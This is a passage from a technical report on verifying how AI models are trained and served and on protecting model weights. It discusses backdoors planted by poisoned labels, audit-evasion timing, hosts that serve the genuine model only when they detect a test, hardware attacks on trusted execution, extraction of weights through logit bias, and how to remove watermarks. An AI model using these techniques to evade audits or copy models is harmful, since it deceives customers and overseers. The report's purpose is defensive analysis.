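| 450 | 45% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Spot checks are good at catching widespread cheating, such as leaving out a tenth of the data, but much weaker against tampering that fits into one segment. The 250 poisoned documents used to train Souly and colleagues' largest model contained about 420,000 tokens, which would fit in a single update of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run (491,520 tokens). A backdoor learned from one update might be weak or fade during later training, so an attacker would probably prefer to insert it near the end of the run. The auditor should therefore always rerun the last few segments as well as the randomly chosen ones.

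Even a modest chance of detection can deter a supplier that has a lot to lose. If the contractor tampers with five deliveries and each audit has a 41% chance of catching it, it has about a 7% chance of going undetected all five times.

Several auditors can also share the work, as Donaghy and colleagues propose for OPEN-1B. If they choose segments at random, they will repeat one another's work, and covering all 1,000 segments would take about 7,500 reruns on average. Assigning the segments is more efficient. A published hash of the completed run proves nothing about segments that no trustworthy person has checked.

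*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) makes the checks during training. After each update, a program multiplies the weights by fixed random directions and hashes the result. A secret edit to a few neurons, like the kind Microsoft's Lazarus technique makes, would almost certainly change this hash. The program also signs a record of each update and replays a random 1% of the updates. In tests on models with up to two billion weights, the method added at most 19% to training time and at most 11% to memory use.

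If a verifier replays 1% of updates, an attacker who spreads poison over 250 updates has a 92% chance of being caught, since 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92. If the attacker poisons 25 updates instead, the chance falls to 22%. The published detection tests spread the tampering evenly, which makes it easier to detect.

The checking program also runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour, because its code and signing key are deliberately hard to extract. They cite a 2003 method for hiding keys in software, which cryptographers broke the following year. The new program may be harder to break, but a buyer that distrusts its supplier should not rely on this assumption alone.

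### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets a supplier prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data it used. Nobody has to repeat the training, and the buyer does not have to trust an auditor or a chip maker.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main steps in proving how a model was trained. The supplier first commits to its data and weights by publishing short fingerprints of them. It then expresses each training update as equations in whole-number arithmetic and proves that it knows values that satisfy all the equations.

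Most of the computation in training is matrix multiplication, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A supplier can prove a sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* rounds with a method called sumcheck. In each round the verifier sends a random challenge, and a supplier with a false total has almost no chance of answering every challenge consistently. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the supplier proves that each input and output appear together in an agreed table.

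*zkDL* (2023) claims to be the first such proof for deep learning. Later proofs handle much larger models, but they differ in what they cover. The table combines figures that Xia and colleagues collected with figures from *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Kaizen and ZkAudit are earlier systems, and *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers LoRA adapters.

| System | What the supplier proves | Weights in the largest model | Time to produce the proof |
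|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One update of the whole model | 10.1 million | 882 seconds |
| ZkAudit | One update, and later facts about the data | 3.5 million | 328 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | One update of an adapter | 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds for models from 3 billion weights up |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on a test | 13 billion | 131 seconds (estimated) |

The largest training proof therefore involves a model with 13 billion weights, but the training changes only the adapter. Proving one update takes 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as performing it. At that rate, proving 1,000 updates would take almost three days, compared with about four minutes for the training. VeriLoRA also takes between 156 and 554 seconds to commit to the data and weights. Nobody appears to have proved the full training of a large language model from scratch.

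Much of the work of producing a proof comes from accounting for every intermediate number. For one adapter update in a model with seven billion weights, Xia and colleagues report that the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The job fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only because the prover handles one layer at a time. The proof also relies on whole-number arithmetic, which makes poor use of chips designed for AI.

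Checking a proof of training is easier than producing one. Xia and colleagues report in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) that a buyer can verify their proofs in under 200 milliseconds. A supplier that swapped in an unapproved example, skipped or reordered updates, or changed the settings would have almost no chance of producing a valid proof. The guarantee holds only within certain tolerances, because the proof approximates some of the original arithmetic.

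zkLLMPoT has a misleading title, because its proof does not cover the training process. The supplier commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test passages, and the supplier proves what score the model achieved on them. This stops the supplier from preparing a special version for the test. But a backdoored model can also score well, so the proof does not help against hidden backdoors. Its time for the largest model is also an estimate that Liang and colleagues put together from measurements of separate operations.

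With ZkAudit, the supplier proves once that the committed data produced the committed weights, and auditors can later request any calculation on either, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. The drone manufacturer could ask how many photographs are labelled "person" without seeing them. However, the supplier must reveal its training method, which is often a trade secret, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025).

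### Trusted execution and its attestations

A trusted execution environment is much faster because it runs the training normally. The processor isolates the program and encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change it. Intel's current version for servers is TDX, AMD's is SEV-SNP, and Nvidia has offered a similar mode on its accelerators since the H100.

If the contractor used such a machine, the drone manufacturer could check the training in four steps:

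1. The manufacturer sends a new random number, so that the contractor can't reuse an old attestation.
2. The processor hashes the software that it loads into the protected area.
3. The training program hashes the base model, photographs and settings, carries out the training, and hashes the finished checkpoint.
4. The processor signs a report containing the random number, the hashes and its own firmware version. The signing key has a certificate from the chip maker.

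The manufacturer then compares the hashes with the approved program, the purchased photographs and the delivered checkpoint. If the training also used accelerators, each one needs its own attestation. A valid report identifies the program but doesn't show that it is free of errors. Somebody still has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the approved hash.

All of this depends on the secrecy of the chip's signing key. Srivastava and colleagues warned in 2024 that customers lose every guarantee if an attacker extracts the key from even one graphics chip. In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that used a small circuit board inserted between a server's processor and its memory:

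- Battering RAM used a board costing about $50 to redirect memory accesses, which broke the protection of Intel's older SGX technology and AMD's SEV-SNP.
- WireTap recorded memory traffic and recovered an SGX attestation key.
- TEE.fail did the same with the newer DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. It recovered attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and also extracted secrets from AMD's SEV-SNP.

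WireTap and TEE.fail exploited a shortcut in the memory encryption: writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually work out a key. With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a false attestation for a program that ran without protection. TEE.fail showed that forged processor attestations also undermine Nvidia's protected mode, which relies on a protected processor to control the accelerator.

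Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand these physical attacks. This is a serious limitation when the supplier owns the machine, because a supplier with a motive to cheat can open the case. Attestation is better evidence if the supplier rents machines from a large cloud host, since the supplier would then need help from someone inside the data centre to carry out the attack.

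Some attacks do not need physical access. In January 2026, researchers at Germany's CISPA research centre published StackWarp, which lets someone who controls an AMD server interfere with programs inside its protected area. AMD has released fixes. Because the signed report includes the firmware version, the manufacturer can reject attestations from machines without those fixes.

### Honest training on poisoned data

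Suppose the contractor trains on the 50,000 purchased photographs with the agreed code and random numbers, and proves every update, but the annotation firm has mislabelled 250 of the photographs to plant a backdoor. Each hash matches the data vendor's list and every rerun gives the recorded weights, but the drone's detector still has a backdoor. The same happens if the backdoor was already in the base model, unless its developer can also prove how it trained that model and on what data.

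A proof of training therefore protects the manufacturer from a dishonest contractor but not from bad data that the contractor used honestly. It also makes a later investigation easier. If someone discovers the false labels, the manufacturer will know that the affected photographs went into this checkpoint, and the contractor can repeat the run without them to measure their effect.

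## How can a customer check which model a remote service runs?

Suppose the drone manufacturer also pays a host to run a large language model that turns inspection results into written reports. The manufacturer sends and receives only text, so it can't hash the model's weights. A proof of how a checkpoint was trained doesn't show that the host is running it.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a host could save money without the customer noticing. The host could run a smaller model, compress the advertised one, skip some layers, drop the early part of a long conversation, or reuse an old answer to a similar question. It could also update the model or change its system prompt. A contract can require notice of such changes, but the customer still needs some way to check.

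Differences can also be accidental. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

### The unauthorised change to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. VentureBeat quotes xAI's explanation that an unauthorised modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, users noticed the fault and Grok was answering normally again after a few hours.

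The change to Grok's system prompt did not alter the model's weights, so checking their hash would not have revealed it. Whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's existing review. According to IT-Online, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. As heise online points out, the company did not explain how someone had gained such extensive access to the prompt.

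Outsiders can't verify the extra checks or the monitoring. They can read the published prompts, but they can't tell whether the running service uses them. Someone who bypasses the review may also bypass the step that updates the public copy.

### Comparing answers with a reference model

If the weights are public, a customer can run the model on a trusted machine and compare its answers with the host's. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the answers will rarely be identical and the customer has to compare many of them statistically.

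Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a practical test. The customer sends each prompt several times to both the service and the reference model. For any two answers to the same prompt, let *k* be the number of positions at which they have the same character. The distance between the two sources is

*D* = (average *k* within the reference answers) + (average *k* within the service's answers) − 2 × (average *k* between the two).

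If both sources run the same model with the same settings, the three averages should be about equal and *D* should be close to zero. If the averages are 12, 14 and 10, *D* is 6. To judge whether a value this large could be due to chance, the customer repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates *D*. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the customer concludes that the sources differ.

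In simulations, a test that compared the tokens in ten answers to each of 25 prompts detected compressed or watermarked models in a median of 77.4% of trials. The test was weaker when it compared characters, which are all that many services return.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each one model at one provider, in the summer of 2024. The endpoints covered four of Meta's Llama models at nine companies. Each audit used 200 or 250 answers from the service and cost less than $1. They repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the repetitions showed a difference.

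They flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of those endpoints was about as far from Meta's model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Every Together AI endpoint passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

A failed test doesn't show what the host changed. The cause could be a different model, compression, a hidden prompt, or a mistake in how the host chooses tokens. The researchers accepted two common levels of numerical precision as honest, so a host would not fail just for using the less precise one.

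### Partial substitution and gradual changes

A dishonest host can make the test much less useful by using a different model for only some answers. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from a compressed copy. When 20% came from the copy, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

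Simpler checks did no better against compression. Classifiers trained to tell original models from compressed ones by their writing were right about half the time, the same as guessing. Asking a model its name was also unreliable, because a system prompt can make it give a different one. Compression hardly changed benchmark scores. The original Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 78.2% on one general-knowledge benchmark, and its compressed version scored 77.8%.

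Larger substitutions are easier to find. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven failed a check that identifies models from their answers to specially chosen questions. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that the identification is probabilistic and that an endpoint may switch models after passing.

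Later tests try to handle partial substitution and closed models:

- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one answer to each prompt from the service. The customer compares it with many answers from a local copy of the model, typically 100, and checks that the service's answers are spread evenly through the ranking.
- *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to give. An honest difference in settings tends to shift all the answers, while partial substitution adds a few odd ones.
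- *KBF* (2026) covers resold closed models by using the developer's official service as the reference. It asks factual questions at the edge of the model's knowledge, where a cheaper model is likely to answer differently.

The third method can't check the official service, but a customer can watch that service for changes by comparing its answers with earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, so even a small change in the weights can change which one the model outputs. The method cost a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method, and the researchers tried it on 131 endpoints.

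The probabilities a model assigns to tokens give a much stronger signal than its text, but a host can withhold them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. Neither text monitoring nor probability monitoring shows whether the model was genuine on the first day.

### Recomputing answers despite rounding differences

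A customer with the weights can also check a particular answer by running the prompt and the answer through their own copy of the model. This is faster than generating the answer, because the model can process all the tokens at once. Cai and colleagues found that generating the answer again and comparing the two is not enough. Even when they set the services they tried and their local copy to always choose the most likely token, none of 100 answers from the services exactly matched the local copy's, because different chips and software round differently, as they do in repeated training runs.

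Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, allow for this by comparing only the largest activations, which rounding affects least. Every 32 tokens, the host records the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer and packs them into 258 bytes. The customer recomputes them and counts how many differ substantially, with a threshold of 38. In honest runs on different chips and software, at most 28 of the 128 differed. At least 67 differed when the researchers added a hidden prompt, even one that only told the model to praise tacos, and at least 125 differed when they used a different model.

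The method made no errors in these tests. It added about 0.26 milliseconds per token for the host, and a check took 81 milliseconds. However, Ong and colleagues say it may not reliably detect 8-bit compression when the two sides use different hardware. It also can't detect a host that writes the answer with a cheaper model and then runs the advertised model over the text to produce the record.

Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR checks how the host chose each token. Common software for running language models adds a random number to the model's score for each token and picks the highest total:

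*zᵢ* = *ℓᵢ* + *T gᵢ*,

where *ℓᵢ* is the score for token *i*, *gᵢ* is the random number, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. If the host and customer use the same seed, they get the same random numbers, and only rounding should make their totals differ.

Suppose the host wrote "cracked", and the customer's totals are 7.31 for "cracked" and 7.33 for "damaged". The gap of 0.02 could easily come from rounding differences. A gap of 2.5 would be suspicious, and many such gaps would show that the host did not run the agreed model with the agreed settings.

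In tests on models with 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. With 300 tokens, Token-DiFR distinguished 4-bit compression from honest rounding almost perfectly (an AUROC above 0.999). Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and the smallest changes were hard to detect in the largest model when the customer had to allow for several kinds of hardware. Token-DiFR requires no extra computation from the host. A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression, but the host has to record and send those activations.

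Both TOPLOC and DiFR require the weights and the whole input, including any system prompt, and a customer of a closed model has neither. Song proposes that the host publish a commitment to its model and prompt, then give a zero-knowledge proof for a random sample of the computation behind each answer. In the prototype, a proof for a model with just 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds. With the default settings, a host could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. Song's paper is a recent preprint by one independent researcher, so others need to check its claims.

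### Attested inference and Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A host can instead run the model in a trusted execution environment and send the customer a signed report of what it loaded. If the report includes hashes of the weights and the system prompt, the customer can detect a change to either one without receiving the weights or the prompt. A change like the one to Grok's prompt would then produce a new hash.

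Cai and colleagues measured how much the protected mode slows an Nvidia H100 running a model with eight billion weights. With 64 simultaneous requests, the mode reduced total output by only 2.9%, but customers waited 16% longer for the first token. With a single request, output fell by 15%.

Few customers can buy attested inference from the largest providers. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock did not offer it through their model interfaces, and that Anthropic and OpenAI did not document it. The paper estimates that providers could comply within two to three years if a regulator required it. *AEX* (2026) proposes signed receipts, which are easier to add. These show only who vouched for an answer, and the signer could have used any model.

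Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, is unusually open to inspection. Apple publishes the software images its servers run and records their hashes in a public, tamper-evident log. A user's device sends a request only to servers whose attested software appears in the log. Researchers can download the images and run them in a virtual machine on a Mac, and Apple has released the source code of some security components.

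Apple releases most of the software only in compiled form, which is harder to examine than source code. The research environment uses demonstration models, so researchers can use it to study how the servers handle requests but not to reproduce the production service's answers. Apple designed the system mainly to keep requests private. Users also have to trust Apple's hardware, because the company designs the server chips itself.

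### What each check requires

| Check | What the customer needs | What the host must provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical comparison of answers | Reference weights or a trusted service | Ordinary answers | Misses compression when the host mixes in genuine answers |
| Token probabilities | Reference weights, or earlier readings to detect changes | The probabilities | Many hosts don't return them |
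| TOPLOC or Activation-DiFR | Reference weights and the full prompt | A record of activations | The host can make a valid record for text from another model |
| Token-DiFR | Reference weights and the full prompt | A shared seed and its method of choosing tokens | Small changes need thousands of tokens |
| Attested inference | Approved hashes and the chip maker's certificate | Special hardware and signed reports | Physical attacks by whoever controls the server |

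The drone manufacturer could start with Token-DiFR if it uses an open model and the host agrees to share seeds. With a closed model, it can watch for changes, but it needs attestation for direct evidence of what is running.

### Hosts that recognise a test

A host can pass many of these checks by running the genuine model only when it expects a check. Cai and colleagues describe a host that compares incoming prompts with known benchmark questions, sends the matches to the genuine model, and answers everything else with a cheaper one. Sending the same prompt ten times, as Model Equality Testing does, could also alert the host. Token-DiFR works without a shared seed if the customer sets the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that a host could run the genuine model only at that setting.

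A better approach is to check ordinary traffic after the host has answered. The manufacturer saves its requests and the answers, with their seeds or activation records, and later recomputes a random selection. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used this idea, with TOPLOC, when training a model on answers from computers its organisers didn't control. The operators had to commit to their records without knowing which ones the organisers would check, and lost their reward if a check failed.

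As with spot checks of training, frequent cheating is much easier to catch than rare cheating. If a host substitutes 20% of its answers, a customer who checks 20 at random has a 99% chance of including at least one substituted answer. If it substitutes 2%, the customer needs to check about 150 for a 95% chance. These figures assume that recomputing a substituted answer reveals the substitution, which is realistic if the host used a different model but less so for a slightly compressed version of the same model and short answers.

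Random checks protect only the customers whose traffic is in the sample. A host could serve the genuine model to a customer known to run audits and a model that is cheaper to run to everyone else. Several customers could make this harder by giving a shared auditor random samples of their own traffic, but they would have to let the auditor read their requests.

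## How can suppliers stop models and data from being extracted?

Some information that helps customers check a remote model, such as token probabilities, also helps others copy it. Suppliers can lose confidential material in three ways: a thief can copy the model's files, a competitor can train a new model on the original's answers, and an attacker can recover pieces of the training data from the model.

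### How a stolen copy endangers the original

Stealing a model breaches confidentiality and also threatens the integrity of every copy still in use. An attacker who has the weights can search on a private computer for inputs that mislead the model, and the supplier can't log or limit the attempts. The attacker can also use the weights to calculate how each small change to a picture affects the answer, which is much faster than trial and error. For example, all drones of one version run the same detector, so a clothing pattern that hides a person from the stolen copy would probably work against the whole fleet.

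The attacker can also rehearse an edit such as Microsoft's Lazarus on the copy, and then needs only brief write access to the original. A model trained on the original's answers is less useful for these purposes, but researchers have known for about a decade that inputs that mislead such an imitation often mislead the original too.

Stolen weights are also cheap to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimate that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model further to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the copy back.

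### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and defined five security levels based on which attackers a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|
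| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, logs of sensitive access, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access for few people, through software that makes copying difficult; approval by several people; two independent layers of security |
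| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, trusted execution environments, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, mathematical verification of key hardware, eight independent layers |

The levels reflect expert judgement, and nobody has measured how often each one stops a real attack. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since begun to turn that level into requirements for data centres, but this does not show that anyone can meet them.

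A supplier also can't make up for a weakness in one area by spending more on another. If a researcher has forgotten about a copy of the weights on a laptop, the guards and isolated network around the main copy won't protect the one on the laptop.

Laboratories say little about which level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says this is "not publicly stated anywhere". In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing, including requiring two people to approve access to weights and limiting outbound traffic. This sounds close to SL3, but Anthropic excluded some insiders with privileged access from its claim. Google DeepMind's safety framework of the same year recommended protection between SL2 and SL4, depending on a model's abilities, but this does not show what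 the company has achieved.

### Why large models are harder to steal

A large model takes time to send over a network. If the files contain *S* bytes and the connection carries *R* bits per second, the transfer takes

*t* = 8*S*/*R* seconds.

A model with one trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could send it out overnight, in about 4.4 hours. If the supplier limits the connection to 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes 18.5 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

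Sending text takes much less network capacity than sending model weights. At about four bytes per token, a connection of 10 megabits per second can carry roughly 300,000 tokens per second, enough for 6,000 people receiving 50 tokens per second each. A strict limit on outgoing bandwidth can therefore be practical for a text service of that size. It is harder to apply to images, backups or copies sent between data centres. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits: some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use.

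A thief can shorten the transfer of the same model to 4.6 days by compressing it to four bits per weight. The thief could also send the files slowly enough to avoid attention, so the supplier needs to track the total sent to each destination as well as the speed. The limit should run on separate hardware, as RAND recommends for SL4, because an intruder who controls the server could switch off a software limit.

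The supplier can test all this by trying to send out a dummy file of the same size, and an outside assessor can watch. RAND's SL4 includes both automated and manual attempts like this. The tests should also cover portable drives, since a pocket-sized drive can hold 2 terabytes.

Traffic limits do little to protect small models. A 50-megabyte detector would pass through the 10-megabit connection in 40 seconds, and a customer who owns a drone already has the file. The manufacturer can encrypt the model with a key held in a protected part of the chip, which makes copying harder but may not stop a well-equipped laboratory.

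Traffic limits also can't protect the know-how behind a model. A short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to pass on some technical insights, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

### What a model's answers reveal about its weights

An ordinary customer of a language model could once recover some of its exact weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues demonstrated this on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

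The method depends on the model's last step. The model has summarised the text so far as a list *g* of *h* numbers, its last hidden layer. It multiplies this list by a matrix *W* to get a score for each token in its vocabulary:

*z* = *Wg*.

A language model's vocabulary is usually much larger than its hidden layer. One LLaMA model, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but a hidden layer of only 4,096 numbers, so its 32,000 token scores can't vary independently.

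A tiny model with three tokens and two hidden numbers gives three scores per answer, which can be plotted as a point in space. All the points lie on one flat surface, because two hidden numbers allow only two independent directions. Anyone who collects enough points can find this surface and conclude that *h* is 2. For a larger model, the observer collects more than *h* lists of scores and uses standard algebra to count the independent directions. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on an open model with a hidden layer of 2,048 numbers, the count stopped rising at 2,048.

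From the same scores, the observer can also recover *WG*, where *G* is an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. *WG* describes the last layer but not the coordinates that the rest of the model uses.

Commercial services showed the probabilities of only a few likely tokens, but they let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, a feature called logit bias. By combining the two, Carlini and colleagues could work out the scores of all the other tokens. They recovered the complete last layers of two older models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish.

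The last layer is a small part of a model. In the seven-billion-weight LLaMA model, it contains 131 million weights, or about 2%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to other layers, and no immediate practical harm from the extraction of the last one.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces before publication to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper suggests several such changes:

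- The service can remove logit bias or replace it with a list of forbidden tokens. Customers who use the feature to control the form of an answer then lose some or all of that control.
- It can refuse requests that use both logit bias and probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive.
- It can add noise to the scores, which makes them less useful to everyone.

Hiding the probabilities altogether would not have been enough, because a slower version of the attack needs only logit bias.

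### The distillation allegations of 2026

A competitor can copy much of a model's behaviour without learning any of its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Companies routinely do this to make smaller versions of their own models. Most leading developers forbid customers to distil their models without permission, and in 2026 two of them accused Chinese companies of doing so on a large scale.

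In a letter of 12 February to a US congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI alleged that Chinese companies used third-party routers and unauthorised resellers to get around its access restrictions.

Eleven days later, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

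The evidence that someone was collecting training data is fairly persuasive. The requests were numerous, repetitive and concentrated on a few abilities, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Identifying the companies behind the accounts is harder. Anthropic linked one campaign to Moonshot because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. It linked another to MiniMax through metadata, infrastructure and the company's public product plans. The second campaign redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check these attributions without the underlying logs.

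The accusations grew during the year. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reports that by September Anthropic blamed seven laboratories. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators associated with Alibaba, and 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) of model distillation. The agencies' support makes the accusations more credible, although some of their information may have come from the American developers.

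The accused companies have said little in public. Liu asked the three companies named in February for comment, and noted in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (2026) that DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the paper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). In that article, Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, called distillation a widely used technique and described the accusations as an attempt to hold back China's progress. China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound".

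Anthropic also has a political interest in the accusations. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes that the company has consistently supported restricting exports to China, and it used the February findings to argue for those restrictions. Computer Weekly adds that many people accuse American developers of training on other people's work without permission. That criticism is about fairness and doesn't make the specific accusations less likely to be true. EconoTimes points out that the published counts don't show how much distillation has contributed to Chinese AI as a whole.

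### Making copying slower

Suppliers can make a model's answers harder to collect or less useful for training a copy, and they can mark the answers or the model so that a copy is easier to recognise.

| Measure | How to test it | Cost to honest users | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits | Count how many answers test accounts can collect | Delays for heavy users | Slow copying |
| Account checks | Have testers open linked accounts under different names | Less privacy and slower registration | Slow copying and may identify the copier |
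| Reduced outputs | Train one student on full answers and another on reduced ones | Less information about how the model reached an answer | Make each answer less useful for copying |
| Watermarks | Train a student on marked answers and look for the mark | Slightly different wording | Help to prove copying |
| Fingerprints | Check whether the mark survives fine-tuning and compression | Little, if the mark stays inactive | Help to prove copying |

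Rate limits are weak when someone copying a model has many accounts. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so a limit of 1,000 would not have stopped the average account. The supplier has to identify which accounts are run by the same copier. Carlini and colleagues warn that this requires pooling all users' queries, which creates a privacy risk.

Even with a perfect identity check, people can get a model's outputs in other ways. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that buying conversations from third parties is much harder to stop than direct collection. The supplier's contractors may also have access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few workers at data-labelling companies obtained an access key through a flaw that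 stayed open for several weeks, and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work.

Anthropic's newer defences focus on Claude's reasoning, the text the model writes before its final answer. This text is particularly valuable to a distiller because it gives a student model worked solutions to imitate. ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic controls how reasoning data move between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block suspicious requests, and bans, caps or charges persistent abusers.

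Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) estimated that these methods had cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%. Anthropic called the evidence early, and no outsider has confirmed it. The company can count only the extraction it detects, so some distillers may simply have become harder to detect. The remaining data could also be useful. If DeepSeek's alleged July campaign had shrunk by 99%, about 121,000 exchanges would have remained, close to the 150,000 in Anthropic's February report.

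Safeguards against extraction also cause problems for honest customers. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, which allows up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million. EconoTimes reports that some developers had to update their software, and that Anthropic resumed charging for certain blocked requests on 24 September.

Hidden restrictions are worse for customers, who can't tell a deliberately poor answer from an ordinary mistake. In June, Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic had planned to make its Fable 5 model less effective, without notice, for requests about developing advanced language models. The company apologised after protests and promised to make the restriction visible. The policy covered more than distillation, but an invisible defence against copying would have the same drawback.

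### Marks that help to prove copying

A text watermark slightly changes which words a model chooses. In one common design, a secret key marks half of the vocabulary as "green" at each step, and the service makes green tokens a little more likely. A student trained on many such answers can pick up the same preference. The supplier then counts the green tokens in the student's text. If there are *k* among *n* tokens, the test score is

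*z* = (*k* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4).

If 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are green, *z* is 4. An unrelated model would score that high by chance about three times in 100,000, assuming the tokens are independent.

In 2024, researchers at Meta detected with high confidence that open models had been trained on watermarked text, even when only 5% of the training text carried the watermark. However, other researchers showed in 2025 that a copier can keep the watermark out of the new model by having another model paraphrase the answers before training. Verification also needs cooperation between organisations, and Zhang, Li and colleagues argue in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) that current arrangements don't provide enough of it.

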